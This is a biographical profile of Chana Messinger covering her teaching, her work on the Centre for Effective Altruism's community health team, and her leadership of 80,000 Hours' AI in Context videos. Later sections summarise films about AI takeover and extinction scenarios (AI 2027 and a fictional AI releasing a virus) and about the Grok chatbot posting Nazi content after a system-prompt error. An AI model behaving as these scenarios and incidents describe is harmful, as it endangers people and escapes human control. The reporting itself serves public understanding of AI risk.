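# Chana Messinger: from Teaching Mathematics to Leading Video at 80,000 Hours

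## What did Chana Messinger study and do before she worked in effective altruism?

Chana Messinger is Head of Video at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She leads the team behind AI in Context, a YouTube channel of documentary-style videos about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. In May 2026 the team had four full-time members including her, according to the 80,000 Hours job advertisement *Open position* (2026). She taught high school mathematics for about nine years before she took a staff job in the effective altruism movement.

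### Effective altruism and the groups around it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. The name dates from 2012. According to *What is effective altruism?* by Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, people from that organisation and 80,000 Hours coined the name when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

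The rationality community overlaps with EA but has its own origins. Its members gather around the website LessWrong and practise techniques for thinking more accurately and reaching their goals. Many of them started with the Sequences, a long series of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2015 talk at an EA conference in Melbourne, Jess Whittlestone divided rationality into epistemic rationality, forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality, advancing one's goals with the resources one has. The community has long been concerned about AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and he found that people struggled to think clearly about those dangers. In 2011 his colleague Anna Salamon volunteered to work on that problem, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied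 Rationality*. She later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does much of the EA movement's organising. It runs conferences, supports hundreds of student and city groups, moderates the online EA Forum and works with the media. Messinger later joined its team of staff who support community members and try to prevent problems among them. In *Building sustainable momentum*, a progress report on 2025, CEA's leaders put that year's growth in the number of people engaging with its programmes at 20–25%, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

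80,000 Hours is named for the rough number of working hours in a career. It helps people find careers tackling what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and offers one-to-one advice, a podcast and a job board. On the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* page, the organisation says it has recently sharpened its focus on careers that can help AI go well.

### Chicago and Columbia

Messinger has a BA from the University of Chicago and an MA from Columbia University, according to her staff biography at the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists her subjects as mathematics for the bachelor's degree and "quantitative social science" for the master's. The master's was probably Columbia's programme in Quantitative Methods in the Social Sciences, though neither employer names it.

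Neither biography includes dates. She probably finished her bachelor's degree in 2012 or 2013, because Brandon Vogt introduced her as a recent graduate in Strange Notions' *Interview with Atheist Blogger Chana Messinger* and listed a 2013 talk among her credits. There is no similar clue to the year of her master's.

Messinger was president of the University of Chicago Secular Alliance, a student group for atheists, agnostics, humanists and other freethinkers, for two years. The group's *About Us* dates from her second year as president, when she was a fourth-year mathematics major heading a board of eight. The group held weekly discussions, ran science and philosophy workshops, debated the InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, hosted outside speakers including the writer Sam Harris, and held a campus event called Sell Your Soul for a Cookie. In a later EA Forum comment, Messinger recalled also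 doing community building for Jewish students at college and finding that "overweening helpfulness" put some people off.

She began speaking publicly in the same period. She spoke at the Secular Student Alliance's 2011 conference, sat on a panel at the 2012 Skepticon, and spoke at the 2013 Chicago Skepticamp and to the group Chicago Skeptics. She also wrote a blog, The Merely Real, and two guest posts for Strange Notions, a website where Catholics and atheists debate. Vogt, who founded the site, is a Catholic convert. She wrote both posts in reply to the Catholic writer Jimmy Akin, one about whether atheism counts as a religion and the other about the relation between science and religion.

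The interview also contains an early sign of her interest in rationality. When asked for three books that represented her outlook, she listed *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* first. This fan fiction by Yudkowsky, in which Harry is a young scientist, brought many readers to LessWrong.

### Teaching, and a contract with MIRI

At the time of the interview, Messinger was about to become a high school mathematics teacher. She went on to teach in Pittsburgh, New York and London, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism biography that doesn't give the schools or the years. In *What Rationality Can Do For EA*, the write-up of a talk she gave in Oxford in about 2022, she said she had taught for nine years. That would mean she started in about 2013, which agrees with the interview. It is unclear whether she studied at Columbia while she was teaching in New York.

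CEA's biography also mentions that she has contracted for MIRI, but it doesn't describe the work or give a date. She may have done research, given her mathematics degree, or something else, since MIRI's interests have been wider than that. According to CFAR, Salamon worked with MIRI on building the rationality community as well as on AI risk.

By the end of her career in schools, Messinger was also teaching adults. In 2021 she and Gavin Leech taught a class called "What's Stopping You?", on the idea that people don't need permission to try things and that many things have never been tried, or tried well. In 2022 she ran a workshop at EAGx Oxford, an EA conference, on the mental habits people fall back on when, for instance, they are confused or criticised.

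### The Maths and Ethics club

The most detailed account of her teaching is *Maths and Ethics*, a week-by-week description, on her personal blog, of a half-hour club she ran at her school. The club was open to Years 7 to 13, roughly ages 11 to 18. The account gives sums in pounds and mentions predictions for 2022, which place the club in her London years, in the 2021–22 school year. She wrote partly from memory and judged each session mainly by how the pupils reacted, so the account is better evidence of what she taught than of what they learned.

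She described the club as "EA-ish" but decided against calling it "Effective Altruism" because she doubted that pupils would know the term. That name also felt like a commitment to a large set of ideas that she was not yet sure how to discuss with children, and she wanted room to make the club less about morality and more about interesting questions. The name she chose suited a maths teacher and unexpectedly attracted pupils who liked mathematics, so she could work through sums on the whiteboard without worrying that she was boring them.

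She opened with expected value, the average result of a gamble over many plays. To find it, one multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Messinger offered a choice between a sure £5 and £12 if a coin came up heads. The gamble is worth

½ × £12 + ½ × £0 = £6,

a pound more than the sure sum. She then asked what the pupils would do if they were picking one option to take a billion times. Over that many flips the average comes out extremely close to £6, and the gambler ends up about £1 billion ahead. On a single flip there is an even chance of getting nothing. One pupil wanted to choose differently in the two cases, and they talked about the certainty she was buying, which here costs £1 in expected value, and about what probability would sway her. For someone who cares only about the average, the options are level when the chance of winning is 5/12, or about 42%. A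 pupil who turns down an even chance therefore wants better odds than the average alone would justify. Messinger did not call that a mistake. She presented expected value as one input to a decision, to which pupils could add whatever else mattered to them.

Another question was whether to take a 5% chance of £1 billion or a guaranteed £10 million. The gamble has an expected value of £50 million, but plenty of sensible people would refuse it because the first £10 million changes a life far more than the next. The following week she took up this declining value of money by asking pupils what they would charge for half an hour of marking, and how long they would keep going at that price. Nobody would go on forever, so they would charge a different amount for the fifth half-hour than for the first, which seemed to be a new idea to them.

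The first session also included a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Only two pupils had come, and Messinger gave them different sheets about a disease threatening 600 people. On one sheet, Treatment A would save 200 people; on the other, 400 people would die under it. These outcomes are identical. On both sheets, Treatment B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, so it would also save 200 people on average. The pupils answered, swapped sheets and answered again. Messinger then pointed out that the sheets described the same choice, which made a strong impression on one of them. Her lesson was that doing the sums keeps people from being swayed by wording.

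Her favourite moment came in the third week. A pupil had heard that taking all the billionaires' money would end poverty, and Messinger suggested looking it up. The group divided the combined fortunes of the ten richest people by the world's population and got a single payment of $149 each. The pupils objected that only the poorest should get the money. They guessed what share of humanity lived on less than $1.90 a day, found that it was 9%, and divided again. This gave $1,660 each, or roughly 2.4 years of income at $1.90 a day. Messinger told them that this was not trivial, and asked whether it solved poverty. The calculation understates what the proposal would raise, because it counts only ten fortunes and the pupil had spoken of all billionaires. It worked better as a lesson in checking a claim, and "just look it up" became a refrain of the club. Even so, Messinger thought the session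 was among those that stuck least, and wondered whether it had been too moralising.

She thought the week-five session, the closest to a standard introduction to EA, also fell a little flat. She used PlayPumps, roundabouts meant to pump water as children played on them, as an example of good intentions falling short, and compared the costs of training guide dogs and of surgery for trachoma, an eye disease that can blind. She thought the best part was an estimate the pupils made themselves. They chose a charity and guessed how many staff a donation would pay for, how many people those staff would help, and how much happier those people would be on a made-up ten-point scale. They then combined the guesses into happiness points per pound.

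The calibration quiz in week six had the largest attendance up to then. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they are 70% sure of turn out right, and likewise for other percentages. Messinger read out questions from an online practice tool, and the pupils wrote each answer on a whiteboard with their confidence as a percentage. The scale began at 50% because each question had two possible answers, and anyone less than 50% sure of one should pick the other. She asked pupils who wrote 100% whether they would promise her a billion pounds if they were wrong. Some pupils were proud of getting only 45% right on a set of questions because that was close to the confidence they had stated.

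Many of them thought overconfidence was bad and underconfidence harmless. Messinger, who was teaching at a girls' school, argued that underconfident people leave decisions to overconfident ones. The next week she added that a 0.1% chance of aliens sounds less confident than a 1% chance, but amounts to being 99.9% sure that there are none.

She was frank that several sessions went less well. When she had pupils write predictions to check after the half-term break, they struggled to think of any and came back with too few to test their calibration. In a session on randomness, she tried to explain Benford's law, the uneven pattern of first digits in many real sets of numbers, without knowing it well enough, and a confused pupil was right that it made no sense as she explained it. A later session on personal productivity was lively, but nobody with a backlog of work or a dread of English essays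 reported progress. She also thought the club, which was a survey of ideas, lacked depth. Research projects would have needed steadier attendance, more commitment from the pupils, more consistency from her and possibly an older group.

The clearest failure was population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people. Messinger planned to ask whether we should "make people happy or happy people" and then discuss the repugnant conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that some plausible principles imply a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. To follow the argument, listeners have to accept at the start that adding a happy person is good. Her pupils questioned how good or realistic happiness was and resisted the hypothetical, so she dropped the plan and they talked about life instead. She attributed this partly to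 their age and partly to their generation's gloominess. She also suspected that questions with definite answers held their interest better. Two weeks earlier they had happily estimated how often the word "animal" appears in books, some by counting it in the nearest book.

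## What did she do at the Centre for Effective Altruism?

Messinger joined CEA full-time in May 2022, on the team then called Community Health. CEA's *Updates from Community Health for Q4 2021 & Q1 2022* gives the month she joined and her first two areas of work, epistemics and high school outreach. She became the team's interim head in November 2022 and was its deputy head by spring 2024.

CEA's pages list Messinger on the Community Health team, not on the separate communications team. CEA (2023) mentioned the two side by side in its mid-year update. The division between them was less clear when she arrived. Media enquiries made up 25 of the 101 cases that Community Health handled between September 2021 and April 2022, and two of her colleagues were trying to get more accurate stories about EA told in public. Messinger's listed duties did not include that work.

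### What the team covers

The team is best known for its casework. People contact it about harassment, conflicts or mental health problems, and staff may listen, advise, talk to the person who made others uncomfortable, warn other organisations, or bar someone from CEA's events. The team also keeps an "ask first" list, which it uses to alert event organisers, employers and grantmakers when an applicant has caused problems before.

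In 2022 this took only about a tenth of the team's time. Much of the rest went to what it called "thin spots", neglected areas of the EA community that it tried to cover itself or find someone else to cover. CEA's *For Group Organisers*, an explainer for people who run local groups, compares the team to a safety net and its work to providing public goods, which would benefit everyone in the community but are not clearly any one organisation's job.

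In May 2023 the team announced that it had changed its name to Community Health and Special Projects. CEA's update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, explained that people associated the old name with mental health and interpersonal harm. The team also advised on risky decisions, programmes for minors and work in geopolitically sensitive places, and it wanted people to report a wider range of concerns.

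According to the same update, the team's scope was very broad and not always clear, and the team lacked the time or expertise to cover everything in it. The team advised anyone starting a related project to "loop us in, but don't assume it's totally covered or uncovered". Someone planning a summer programme for teenagers, for example, should tell the team but not assume that it has already dealt with the risks, or that nobody has thought about them.

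This vagueness caused trouble. In a comment probably from September 2023, she introduced herself as Chana, agreed with critics that the team's role was not always clear, and apologised for the difficulties. She thought only some of the ambiguity was inherent in the work. Under the May update, a commenter had objected that a team partly responsible for managing risk was broadening its interests just after EA had suffered several disasters. A team member replied that everything on its list except epistemics was included as a possible source of the biggest risks. Epistemics was one of Messinger's two specialisms, so half of her usual job had a different justification from most of the team's work.

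### Her titles and the interim period

Messinger became interim head of CEA's Community Health team because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. CEA was then a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States. Nicole Ross, who led the team, sat on the American charity's board, and in November 2022 she stepped back from the team to deal with the crisis there. The May 2023 update lists Messinger as "Interim Head and Community Health Analyst".

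That update, dated 10 May, gave a 90% confidence interval of one to six more weeks for the arrangement, so it would have ended between 17 May and 21 June. CEA's pages don't give the actual end date. In her September comment, Messinger called herself "a manager" on the team, and in January 2024 Effective Ventures again named Ross as its leader. In May 2024 CEA's staff page listed Messinger as Deputy Head of Community Health and Special Projects, and she described herself as deputy head on her Forum profile. It is unclear when she took that title.

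As interim head, she oversaw an internal review of the team's casework in spring 2023, after questions about how it had handled past reports. Two colleagues wrote retrospectives. The team sent anonymised versions of old cases to outsiders for comment, and Messinger interviewed several human resources professionals, ombudspeople and an employment lawyer. She did not report to Ross during the review, partly to limit conflicts of interest.

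### High school outreach

In February 2023 Messinger said she normally specialised in community epistemics and EA projects involving high schoolers or other minors. The 2024 staff page lists much the same two duties, so she seems to have kept them after her time as interim head.

The team took outreach to minors seriously because it could do harm if it went wrong. The team asked organisers to give notice of any activity with minors so it could check the people involved against the "ask first" list, and offered help with safeguarding. Messinger's colleague Catherine Low had begun supporting such projects in late 2021. Messinger, who had just come from years of teaching, became the named contact for them when she joined.

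Little of this work is public, and CEA does not name the projects she supported. The clearest evidence of it is *Our Boring Advice For Teens*, a document she shared on the Forum in October 2022. The Forum's topic page on the team, *CEA Community Health and Special Projects Team*, lists that post.

### Tools for thinking together

Her work on community epistemics is easier to follow. In January 2023, while she was interim head, she and a contractor, Victoria Brook, began a series of tutorials on software for what they called collaborative truth-seeking. The idea was that people in EA often work together remotely and need to explain complicated models to each other, see where they disagree and find out which disagreements matter. Tools for this existed but were underused, and the instructions were often poor.

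The collected series *Tools for collaborative truth seeking* begins with Guesstimate, a kind of spreadsheet that accepts ranges instead of single numbers and calculates the range of the answer. Messinger's pupils had done a simpler version of this calculation in their charity estimate. The later tutorials cover ways of drawing probabilities, the screen recorder Loom, the shared whiteboard Excalidraw, forecasting sites and prediction markets, Squiggle (a small programming language for estimates under uncertainty) and Polis, which groups people by the statements they agree with. Each post came with a practice exercise and a live session.

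All ten posts in the series, including the announcement and two retrospectives, appear on Messinger's Forum profile, which suggests that she is credited as a co-author of each. However, Brook published them and collected, wrote or recorded the tutorials. Messinger seems to have contributed mainly by choosing the tools. She gathered candidates from friends, Twitter and her own use, asked for feedback in a Slack group on epistemics, and mostly picked whatever looked easiest to use in each category. Brook later thought it had been a mistake not to ask where the list came from, because not knowing made it hard to explain why particular tools were included or left out.

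After six months, Brook reported moderate reach for about 55 hours of work. The Excalidraw tutorial did best, with 3,400 views on the Forum and 3,100 on YouTube. The eight live sessions drew an average of two people each. Guesstimate gained 1,120 users, a rise of about 5%, but Brook did not know whether the series had caused any of it. Someone at an EA organisation reported using one of the tools much more. The figures show that people looked at the tutorials, but give very little evidence about whether anyone reasoned better as a result.

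Earlier that January, Messinger had also posted *Enter Scott Alexander's Prediction Competition* on the Forum, a short notice about a forecasting contest run by Alexander, a blogger popular in the rationality community. Such contests reward calibration, which she had taught at her school club.

### "Correctly Calibrated Trust"

Her fullest essay on community epistemics from this period is *Correctly Calibrated Trust*, posted on 23 June 2023. She credited many of its examples to a call with Asya Bergal, who had been having similar thoughts. The essay applies the idea of calibration to people and organisations. She argued that people in EA generally feel that its members and projects are sound. This feeling is often right, but it depends on a few signs of approval and the absence of complaints, and people probably give both too much weight. After FTX, she wanted them to know how little they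 could learn from that feeling.

She started with the signs of approval, mainly grants. When a big EA funder backs a project, outsiders may infer that the funder thinks highly of it. But some funders make many speculative bets and expect most of them not to be especially valuable. A funder may be unexcited by a research plan and pay for it anyway because the researcher will learn from it. It may even doubt someone's competence but decide that other strengths outweigh those doubts. The public usually sees only the grant and can't tell these cases apart. Messinger still counted a grant as some evidence, since serious enough concerns would lead a funder to reject an application. She also said several times that she was not a grantmaker and had not checked all her guesses with one.

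Popularity was, if anything, a less reliable signal. She admitted that she had seen a highly upvoted Forum post, assumed it reflected the new consensus, and then learned in conversation that plenty of people disliked it and would never bother to comment.

The second half of the argument is that a clean reputation is weaker evidence than it feels, because people often keep quiet about their concerns. They are slow to say bad things about others because it can start a fight or smear someone unfairly, and much of what they know is confidential. Gossip also stays within social circles, so something "everyone knows" may be known in only one circle. Sometimes everyone has doubts but keeps quiet because they think everyone else is impressed.

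The essay has no figures, but invented ones show how weak it can be. Suppose that 10% of organisations have a serious problem, that a job applicant would hear about such a problem 30% of the time, and that sound organisations never attract rumours. An applicant who has heard nothing should put the chance of a problem at

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%,

which is not much better than 10%. If word got round 90% of the time, silence would bring the figure down to about 1%. Messinger's claim amounts to saying that people in EA behave as if they were in the second situation when they are closer to the first.

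She advised individuals to ask around whenever a decision depended on trust. Someone considering a job, for example, should talk to people who have worked there, as she had when she last applied for jobs. She also recommended being specific about what one trusts a person to do. In *Trust is a two-argument function*, a short companion post from the same day, Messinger (2023) described trust as a function of two inputs, a person and a domain, because someone can be reliable in one area and not in another.

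She was much less sure what the community as a whole should do. She suggested more rigorous gossip, in which people who pass on a story say how they know it, when it happened and how confident they are in it. She was also drawn to the radical openness of the investment firm Bridgewater, where staff rate each other's abilities, but thought the strongest version would be hard on people and put many off. She also suggested that people ask her own team, which would share what it could or give a deliberately uninformative answer, so that nobody could tell whether it knew nothing or couldn't say. She doubted that this would work if many people asked.

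A year later, on 4 June 2024, she posted a link to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The link is weak evidence of her own views, but the piece's subject fits the essay, since people who mistake an organisation for an auditor may trust the companies it works with too much.

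### Should the team have left CEA?

Asking the team about someone's reputation only helps people who trust the team, and the team's independence was already in dispute when the essay appeared. In late April 2023, Kaleem (2023) had argued in *Two things that I think could make the community better* that the team should leave CEA. Kaleem had contracted for CEA and then worked for the operations arm of Effective Ventures. He thanked the team warmly for its work, but objected that a team serving the whole community belonged to one organisation within that community.

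Kaleem listed several ways this could go wrong. The team might treat damaging information about a CEA colleague differently from information about anyone else. It might receive complaints about CEA while helping CEA with its public relations. People who had fallen out with another part of CEA might stay away because they expected unfair treatment, and colleagues could share private information over Slack without a formal request. He wanted the team to become a sponsored project first and eventually a fully independent organisation. He accepted that this would cost money and that the team would lose operational support and easy coordination. He said he had based his case on conversations and his own reflection, and had no data on how many people shared the worry.

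Replying as interim head, Messinger wrote that the team had been considering the same move and that the decision did not feel obvious, largely for the reasons he gave. Leaving would not by itself remove conflicts of interest, she wrote, because an independent team would still have a board, a director and funders. She thought the team had acted quite independently of CEA in practice, but conceded that outsiders could not see this. She also mentioned other ways to gain independence, such as more varied funding or an endowment, which the team had not yet examined in depth.

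She was careful, and a little defensive, about whether people had lost trust in the team. She had no direct evidence that overall trust had fallen, though she thought it very reasonable to suspect it had. She warned that people might come to believe it mainly because they heard others say it. When she sought feedback from people who had lost trust, few responded, even anonymously. She did not claim this was good news, since they might have been too upset or too busy to answer.

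Kaleem had also proposed regular reviews by professionals from outside EA. Drawing on recent interviews, Messinger replied that HR consultants mostly either optimise for one thing, such as reducing a company's legal risk, or have no experience of work like her team's. She said that HR departments deal with their own employer's staff, while her team worked with people across many organisations and put more emphasis on confidentiality. Ombudspeople were more similar in their confidentiality, but her team tried harder to act on what it heard. When she explained the job to experts, they often told her that it sounded complicated or hard. She was still open to outside advice and asked for suggestions, but she expected to have to adapt it to a situation the advisers had never faced.

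One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews, suggesting that if no other profession combined these functions, perhaps other movements had learned by trial and error to keep them apart. The commenter argued that people can't "unhear" what they are told in confidence, so whoever supports someone through a crisis should not be in a position to judge that person later. The commenter suggested offering people who seek personal help the option of an outside contractor, with a firm barrier between that contractor and anyone who makes decisions about them.

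This is a better argument than Kaleem's for splitting up the work, because it would apply even if the whole team left CEA. Messinger had part of an answer. She thought the team could do much more good if it could act on what people told it, with their consent, and two months earlier she had noted that a separate team might make it harder to spot patterns of bad behaviour. That is a strong reason to keep reports of harassment in one place, but a weaker reason for the same people to handle someone's private mental health crisis, where there may be no pattern to find. The team remained part of CEA, which in October 2026 listed Julia Wise, one of Messinger's former colleagues, as Community Health Lead.

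## How did she come to lead video at 80,000 Hours, and what has the team made?

According to 80,000 Hours' review of its work up to mid-2025, the organisation decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme and hired Messinger to run it, and she started as head of video in February 2025. She was still deputy head of her CEA team in May 2024. It is unclear when she left CEA or why she moved.

80,000 Hours had published articles and long podcast interviews for over a decade, but it saw people engaging more with video than with text. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, but an analysis in spring 2025 suggested that its advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It cut that spending and put more into material people would find for themselves, starting with video.

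At the same time, 80,000 Hours was narrowing its focus. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely. AGI is, roughly, AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and 80,000 Hours thought it could plausibly arrive by 2030, before many people had worked on the risks. According to the version on the organisation's own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, AI had topped its list of problems since 2016, so the change was in how much of the organisation would work on it. The podcast and the new video programme were to explain the main debates and correct misconceptions. Messinger has since defended the decision.

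Messinger first recruited for short videos. On 15 April 2025 she advertised on the EA Forum for a contract editor who could turn footage, audio and notes into a draft within 24 to 48 hours. 80,000 Hours wanted the videos to start changing the public conversation about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Messinger wrote that anyone who watched a lot of TikTok could probably learn the software, and that the team wanted to make many videos quickly and see what worked.

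She also made short videos of her own. In July the team described these as an experiment and had not decided what form her work on camera would take. By then she had appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and in a video by Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube.

### What was new about AI in Context

80,000 Hours had made videos before, including two of about ten minutes each that summarised its "problem profiles", articles that make the case for working on a particular problem. One covered AI and the other catastrophic pandemics. Phoebe Brooks, a filmmaker, wrote and directed them, and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez narrated. 80,000 Hours advertised both, and a viewer noticed that the AI video had 1.1 million views but only about 500 likes. A staff member agreed in reply that unpaid growth would bring more likes and comments, but thought many fewer people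 would have seen the videos without advertising.

In late 2024, the podcast team had also begun filming its long interviews with experts. That team, now called the studio team, is separate from Messinger's. AI in Context makes scripted documentaries with a presenter, a plot, sets and a professional film crew.

According to 80,000 Hours' May 2026 advertisement, Messinger leads the video team, Aric Floyd presents the videos and is one of the main scriptwriters, Brooks leads production and editing from London, and Sage Bergerson runs operations. Floyd worked as a film and television actor in Los Angeles while on leave from a physics degree at Stanford, according to 80,000 Hours' staff page. Brooks had directed short films, music videos and commercials, and Bergerson has a master's degree in machine learning.

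### Opening with AI 2027

The channel launched on 9 July 2025 with "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a 34-minute film about AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project had published earlier that year. The scenario combines numerical forecasts with a story about how superhuman AI might arrive. It has two endings, one in which humanity dies out and one in which a few people hold unprecedented power.

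In announcing the channel on the EA Forum, the team explained why it had begun there. A new channel has no reputation, and the team wanted a story that a wide audience would have reason to watch without yet knowing or trusting the people telling it. It thought a video called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" would depend more on trust the viewer already had. The film was meant to convey four points:

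- superintelligence is plausible
- it might come soon
- it might largely determine how the coming years and decades play out
- it is not on track to go well

One Forum reader had the opposite intuition about trust, arguing that a story made of specific predictions requires more trust in the presenter than an abstract model whose assumptions and alternatives are laid out for inspection. The reader and the team were partly talking about different things. People need little trust to watch a story to the end, but a good deal to believe that events will happen as it describes. The team's reasoning explains why people would click on the film better than it explains why they should accept the four points, none of which depends on the details of one scenario. Matt Reardon later criticised the film along similar lines, for not making an argument.

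The film had 178,000 views by its third day, nearly two million after a week and more than three million after a month. The channel already had over 100,000 subscribers that summer, according to an 80,000 Hours job advertisement, *Video Operations Associate/Specialist* (2025). Messinger wrote in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (2025) that the team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. When she posted this retrospective on Christmas Eve, the film had 8.9 million views, and it passed 10 million in 2026. It also drew about one like for every 24 views, compared with one for every 2,200 for the advertised AI explainer.

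Some of that audience came from 80,000 Hours, which sent the film to about 500,000 newsletter subscribers. But Messinger noted that the click-through rate, the share of people who clicked when YouTube showed them the video, rose over time. So the strangers who were shown the video later were more likely to click than the early audience, which included many newsletter readers.

### The job listings

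The film ended by sending viewers to 80,000 Hours, which started an argument under the announcement. An academic who had once written a report with OpenAI staff followed the links from the video to careers advice and then to the job board. Three of the top five jobs that week were at companies trying to build AGI: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There was an article on whether to work at such companies, but it was much harder to find. The academic guessed that 1% of viewers might consider changing career, which would mean tens of thousands of people following the same links.

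The critic thought it was possible to do good inside these companies, but gave several reasons for caution. Safety research there had often helped the companies ship products and advance their models. Governance staff had made the companies look more trustworthy than they were. The critic had come to trust OpenAI more through working with its researchers, and learned only later that its leaders had been writing contracts under which departing staff could lose their equity for criticising the company. The flow of talent into industry had also weakened academic work on AI safety, which might have supplied independent critics and government advisers. The critic proposed modest remedies: keeping company jobs off the top of the list in the week of a launch, flagging them as high-risk, sending people to the article first, or asking them a few questions before showing the listings.

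A second commenter wanted the jobs removed altogether. They considered the AI industry reckless and much of its safety work public relations, and complained that the board listed jobs in lobbying and in making models more capable.

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, answered that 80,000 Hours does not post jobs advancing capabilities at the leading AI companies, and asked which listings the commenter meant. He said the board was meant to list jobs that could really contribute to safety, admitted that it could contain mistakes, and invited people to report them.

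Another reader asked whether the board might list a harmful job on the grounds that a conscientious person would do less damage in it than whoever else might be hired. The reader thought this would be misleading, since the board describes its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Barnes ruled it out as "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He also ruled out jobs that someone would have to do badly in order to do good. He acknowledged one harder case, a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a typical user of the board would make it better, though he couldn't think of an example.

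Barnes explained fairly clearly which jobs belong on the board. The second commenter's objection was more fundamental, because someone who believes that nobody can reliably control superintelligent AI will not accept any safety job at these companies as useful. The academic's complaint was easier to meet, since it concerned the order of the listings and the absence of a warning, but Barnes's answers addressed neither. The complaint was also consistent with 80,000 Hours' stated views. In its strategy announcement four months earlier, 80,000 Hours had given working at an AI company as an example of a role in which people can do a lot of accidental harm.

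80,000 Hours has since become more openly critical of AI companies. By November 2026 it had published a plea by its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, for all staff at these companies to reconsider whether their current job was their best chance to have an impact, and to move if it wasn't.

### The second video: Grok

The team said the success of its first video was probably very lucky and that it expected much lower numbers for the second, which 80,000 Hours announced in the post *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*. The second video, "If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One", came out on 2 October 2025. It is about Grok, a chatbot that can post directly on Twitter and is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Earlier that year Grok had abruptly begun sexually harassing users, posting Nazi sentiments and calling itself "MechaHitler".

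The film traces the episode to a mistake in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The faulty instructions were surprisingly close to what xAI had intended. The film then covers xAI's safety record, Musk's shift from prominent advocate of caution to a more mixed stance, and the competition between AI companies.

The team chose the subject partly to test whether high production values, a strong story and a length of 35 to 40 minutes had made the first film work, and whether it could write its own story without a well-known scenario to adapt. The second video had 2.7 million views by 24 December and passed three million early in 2026. This is good evidence that the team could succeed with its own story, but it doesn't show which of the other features mattered, because both films had all of them. The subject probably mattered a great deal, as Messinger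 recognised. The BBC World Service had an unusual success with its own video on AI 2027, and the first film still drew more viewers than the Grok video on most days after the Grok video's launch.

Messinger's retrospective includes figures for both productions:

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make | about 9 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
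| Total, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by 24 December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |

The totals assume about 450 hours of staff time for each film, though Messinger reused the first film's figure for the second instead of asking her colleagues again. They imply a value of about $240 an hour for that time, so staff accounted for roughly two-thirds of the cost. The second film was more expensive because the team filmed in the San Francisco Bay Area and spent more on props. Dividing hours watched by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both films, almost the full length of one of the earlier explainers. The figures don't show what viewers did afterwards, which Messinger called the biggest open question for her team.

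Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the Grok video twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. Messinger saw no clear effect on views, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

In 2026 the video won the People's Voice award for Best Documentary Storytelling at the Webbys, annual awards for work on the internet. The public votes online for this award. A jury picks a separate winner in each category, according to Marketing Brew's *The advertising, media, and PR award winners from the 30th annual Webby* (2026), so the prize reflects the film's popularity more than the judgement of other filmmakers. The Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026) lists Messinger as a producer and writer, Floyd as writer and host, and Brooks as producer, director and editor.

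### The third video: a whole argument

The third video, released in the first five months of 2026, is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Before the book came out, Messinger had urged on the Forum that other organisations prepare for readers who would finish it and want to help.

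80,000 Hours said it made this choice because the team felt it had been "circling around" its central message in the first two films, and wanted to go through at least one complete argument that humanity could lose control of AI and be destroyed. This partly answered the criticism that the AI 2027 film had told a story without making a case. The new film still has a story, adapted from the fictional scenario in the book, but the team uses it to explain the argument and tells viewers where it disagrees with the book's authors.

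Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the film draws on people with a range of views about the book. They include Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress; Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team also tried to be clearer about what viewers could do next, which it thought it had handled less well before. It built a web page that sorts people by whether they need more background, more skills or a list of opportunities.

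Viewers on the Forum praised the production but were less sure of the explanation. One thought the film might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Another didn't understand why Sable, the AI in the story, released a virus and then let it stop at a tenth of the population, or what Sable was trying to achieve in the section on extinction. These are only two viewers, but a confusing plot matters more in a film meant to lay out an argument than in one meant mainly to get attention. Like the first two films, this one had passed a million views by May 2026.

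### How the team works, and what has changed since

Writing is the longest part of making a video. Messinger said the team rests after each launch, collects ideas, and then spends about four weeks on a script. It looks for stories it can attach technical points to. Filming takes two or three days in a rented studio, and a single round of edits can bring more than 200 comments. The team didn't finish the scripts for the first two films until the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceovers.

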